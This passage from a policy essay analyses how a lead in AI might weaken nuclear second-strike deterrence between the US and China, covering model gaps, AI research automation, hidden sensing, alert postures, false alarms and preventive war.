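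Even so, 6.4 years is short compared with the life of a submarine. A navy that had just bought 12 boats could not replace them in time, and would have to depend on things it could change quickly, such as patrol areas, decoys and the software used to listen for hunters. AI would speed up work on those too, and the scenario does not restrict the gains to one country. Whichever side had put most of its money into equipment that takes decades to build and use up would lose.

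### How far ahead the leading models are

Pimpale put the American lead over China at seven months and thought it could easily reverse. Later measurements are close to that or lower. Raschka's three-month figure compares the best downloadable model, which is Chinese, with the best public models on general benchmarks. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI found a gap of six to seven months in cybersecurity (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). Both figures leave out models that the leading companies have built but not released, so the true gap may be larger.

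A building programme would take two to five years. If both countries started on the same day, then after seven months the follower would have tools as good as those the leader started with, and most of the programme would still be to come.

But the same seven months can mean a large gap in ability when AI is improving quickly. METR reported in November 2026 that the length of software tasks AI can complete was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, a model seven months ahead of its rival can handle tasks almost four times as long, and a model three months ahead about 1.8 times as long.

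Pimpale expects the gap to widen once AI does much of the work of improving AI, because the better system would improve faster. He also suspects that the leading laboratories are close together today partly because researchers change jobs and take secrets with them, which governments could stop.

Two companies have published figures on how much of their research AI now does. OpenAI estimated in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) that in October its agents completed, without help, 46 per cent of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. Success rates ranged from 25 per cent for writing the code that serves models to users to 79 per cent for monitoring training runs. Anthropic estimated in September that its model Claude had led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up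 from under 1 per cent in February.

These figures are shares of work, not speeds. If the work Claude led had taken no time and everything else had taken as long as before, Anthropic's research would have gone about 1.35 times as fast. The real gain was probably larger, because Claude also helped with the other 74 per cent. It was still far short of tenfold, but the share Claude led rose from 1 to 26 per cent in six months and could be very different a year later.

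### Why better models might not mean better weapons first

All of those figures describe software research, where an experiment can finish overnight. Sensors and rockets need physical tests, which take time however good the AI is.

Military organisations add further delay. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed, thinks the effect of AI on armed forces depends mainly on how well they absorb it. He compared them to someone sitting in front of a feast with their jaw wired shut. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, write that bringing AI into American nuclear operations is clearly a lower priority for the Pentagon than using it for planning, intelligence analysis and office work. The Pentagon has already used AI for intelligence and planning in operations in Iran.

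This is only indirect evidence about weapons programmes, because a department can be slow to use AI in nuclear command but quick to use it to design satellites. It still suggests that an AI lead would affect intelligence analysis some years before it affected factories.

### What a leader could hide

Intelligence analysis is also the easiest part to hide. Winter-Levy points out that rivals can see a country filling the ocean with sensors or building huge missile defences, and can respond. They might never learn that better software was finding their trucks in pictures the country already collected. Pruet and colleagues raise the same worry about science, since AI could make a discovery inside a data centre that outsiders couldn't observe.

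Pimpale suggests that a state could hide some hardware too. It might add radar to a large communications satellite network such as SpaceX's Starlink, or disguise nuclear weapons in orbit as data centres, though putting them there would break the Outer Space Treaty. Interceptors are much harder to disguise. So are laser satellites for finding submarines, because they have few other uses. Secrecy could therefore help a state far more in finding weapons than in stopping the missiles that survived an attack.

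If the programme is secret, the last column of the table applies. Every response in that column comes late, and only forces that can move at once have a short window. But the programme has to stay secret. If it had a 2 per cent chance of exposure each month, it would have about a 62 per cent chance of staying hidden for two years and 38 per cent for four, so a faster programme is also easier to keep secret.

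Another drawback of a hidden capability is that it cannot frighten anyone. Pimpale argues that a state that built its forces openly might get a rival to give in without a war, but would give the rival time to work on countermeasures. A state that built them in secret would gain from them only by attacking, and its leaders would have to trust a system that had never been used against the real target. Lalwani doubts that a president would act on an AI system's claim to know where all of China's nuclear weapons are, however certain the system seemed.

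The retaliating side can protect itself against a secret breakthrough without detecting it. Routinely varying patrol routes, rotating decoy designs and keeping more trucks away from their garrisons would all make the breakthrough less valuable. These measures cost money every year, whether or not the threat exists.

### Raising the alert

A state can respond fastest with the equipment it already has, by driving its missile trucks out of their garrisons, sending more submarines to sea and mounting stored warheads on missiles. Pimpale expects that a state that came to doubt its submarines might keep its trucks on patrol all the time. Moving trucks out and mounting warheads would help China a great deal, since its trucks are usually at their bases and most of its warheads are in storage.

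But a higher alert level is hard to sustain. A navy that sends its relief submarine out early has nothing ready to replace either boat when both come home. Crews get tired and vehicles wear out. The target would also have to know when to end the alert, and a leader with hidden sensors could wait until then.

A state could keep up launch on warning for longer, because it puts little extra demand on the missiles in peacetime. But an attacker can shorten the warning time by firing submarine missiles on low paths, which take only about ten minutes to arrive. Lieber and Press thought in 2006 that Russian leaders would need at least 15 minutes to understand a warning and respond. A state in that position will be tempted to remove people or steps from the decision. *Could AI Change Nuclear Deterrence* (2025), a summary of Winter-Levy and Lalwani's analysis by the Bulgarian news site Fakti, includes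 this danger among the effects of AI-enabled attacks on command systems.

False alarms show what is at risk. According to Pimpale, in 1980 President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, was told in the middle of the night that hundreds of missiles were on their way. He was a minute from telephoning the president when another caller told him it was a mistake. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported an American attack, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, decided it was a false alarm.

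Suppose, for illustration, that a serious false alarm reaches a country's leaders once every ten years, and that they would launch in one such case out of a hundred. The chance of an accidental war is then 0.1 per cent a year, or about 2 per cent over 20 years. If shorter deadlines raised the chance of launching to one in twenty, the risk would be 0.5 per cent a year, or almost 10 per cent over 20 years. Assuming an accidental war and a disarming strike would be equally bad, the new policy would make sense only if it cut the yearly chance of a disarming strike by more than 0.4 percentage points.

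Some versions of launch on warning are less dangerous. A 1981 American directive kept the policy of not relying on an irrevocable launch of nuclear forces on warning, but required the country to be ready to launch its bombers, which can turn back. Other adjustments carry smaller risks. Winter-Levy mentions driving trucks faster, which leads to more crashes, using radios less, and letting junior commanders decide to fire.

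Horowitz (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that the surer a state is that its nuclear forces would survive an attack, the less likely it is to give AI dangerous jobs. A state that feared being disarmed might use AI to detect attacks faster, although engineers would have to train the system on simulated attacks because almost no real examples exist. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged a warning of incoming American missiles to be false, but an officer using such a system might trust the warning.

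Horowitz also gives reasons to expect restraint. Armed forces want systems that work, and leaders don't like giving up control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Since 2022, the United States has promised a human role in every critical step of that decision, and in November 2024 it agreed with China that people should keep control of nuclear weapons. Both commitments came from governments that felt fairly secure, so they are weaker evidence of what a frightened government would do.

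### Acting on a forecast

A state might act before its rival has developed a new capability. Pruet and colleagues argue that it is stabilising for states to believe they have time to respond, because this removes the reason to act early. If AI brings advantages gradually, the state that is behind has little reason to attack, since it would lose more from war than from waiting. If it expects its rival to gain a sudden and decisive advantage, preventive war starts to look attractive.

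Pimpale expects states to react well before the large projects are finished. They would build more weapons, shorten decision times, interfere with each other's satellites and target the chips and laboratories that an AI lead depends on. He thinks measures against a rival's AI are most effective early. By the time a state was desperate enough to bomb data centres, its rival would probably have trained the models it needed, and running models takes far less computing than training them. Bombing data centres could also start the war it was meant to prevent. Many American data centres are in northern Virginia, close to Washington, and missiles aimed at them might look like an attempt to kill the country's leaders.

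A treaty has a similar problem with timing. Pimpale argues that the leader would bargain on the strength it expected to have later, so the terms for the weaker state would get worse every year. The weaker state would do best to make concessions early, when it had the least proof that it would be disarmed. The leader would have to prove that it was keeping its side of the bargain, and Pimpale suggests that it could hand over some of its military technology as a guarantee.

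*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that China could probably keep up, because it has its own AI industry and could use the time that deterrence gave it. Russia has far more warheads than China but almost no ability to compete in AI, so the same time would help it much less.

Winter-Levy offers some reassurance from the 1940s, when the United States had nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union did not. American leaders did not attack, partly because they thought the public would not accept it and did not want another war. A government that decided today that it had time to wait would be relying on a rival's leaders to think the same way ten or fifteen years from now.
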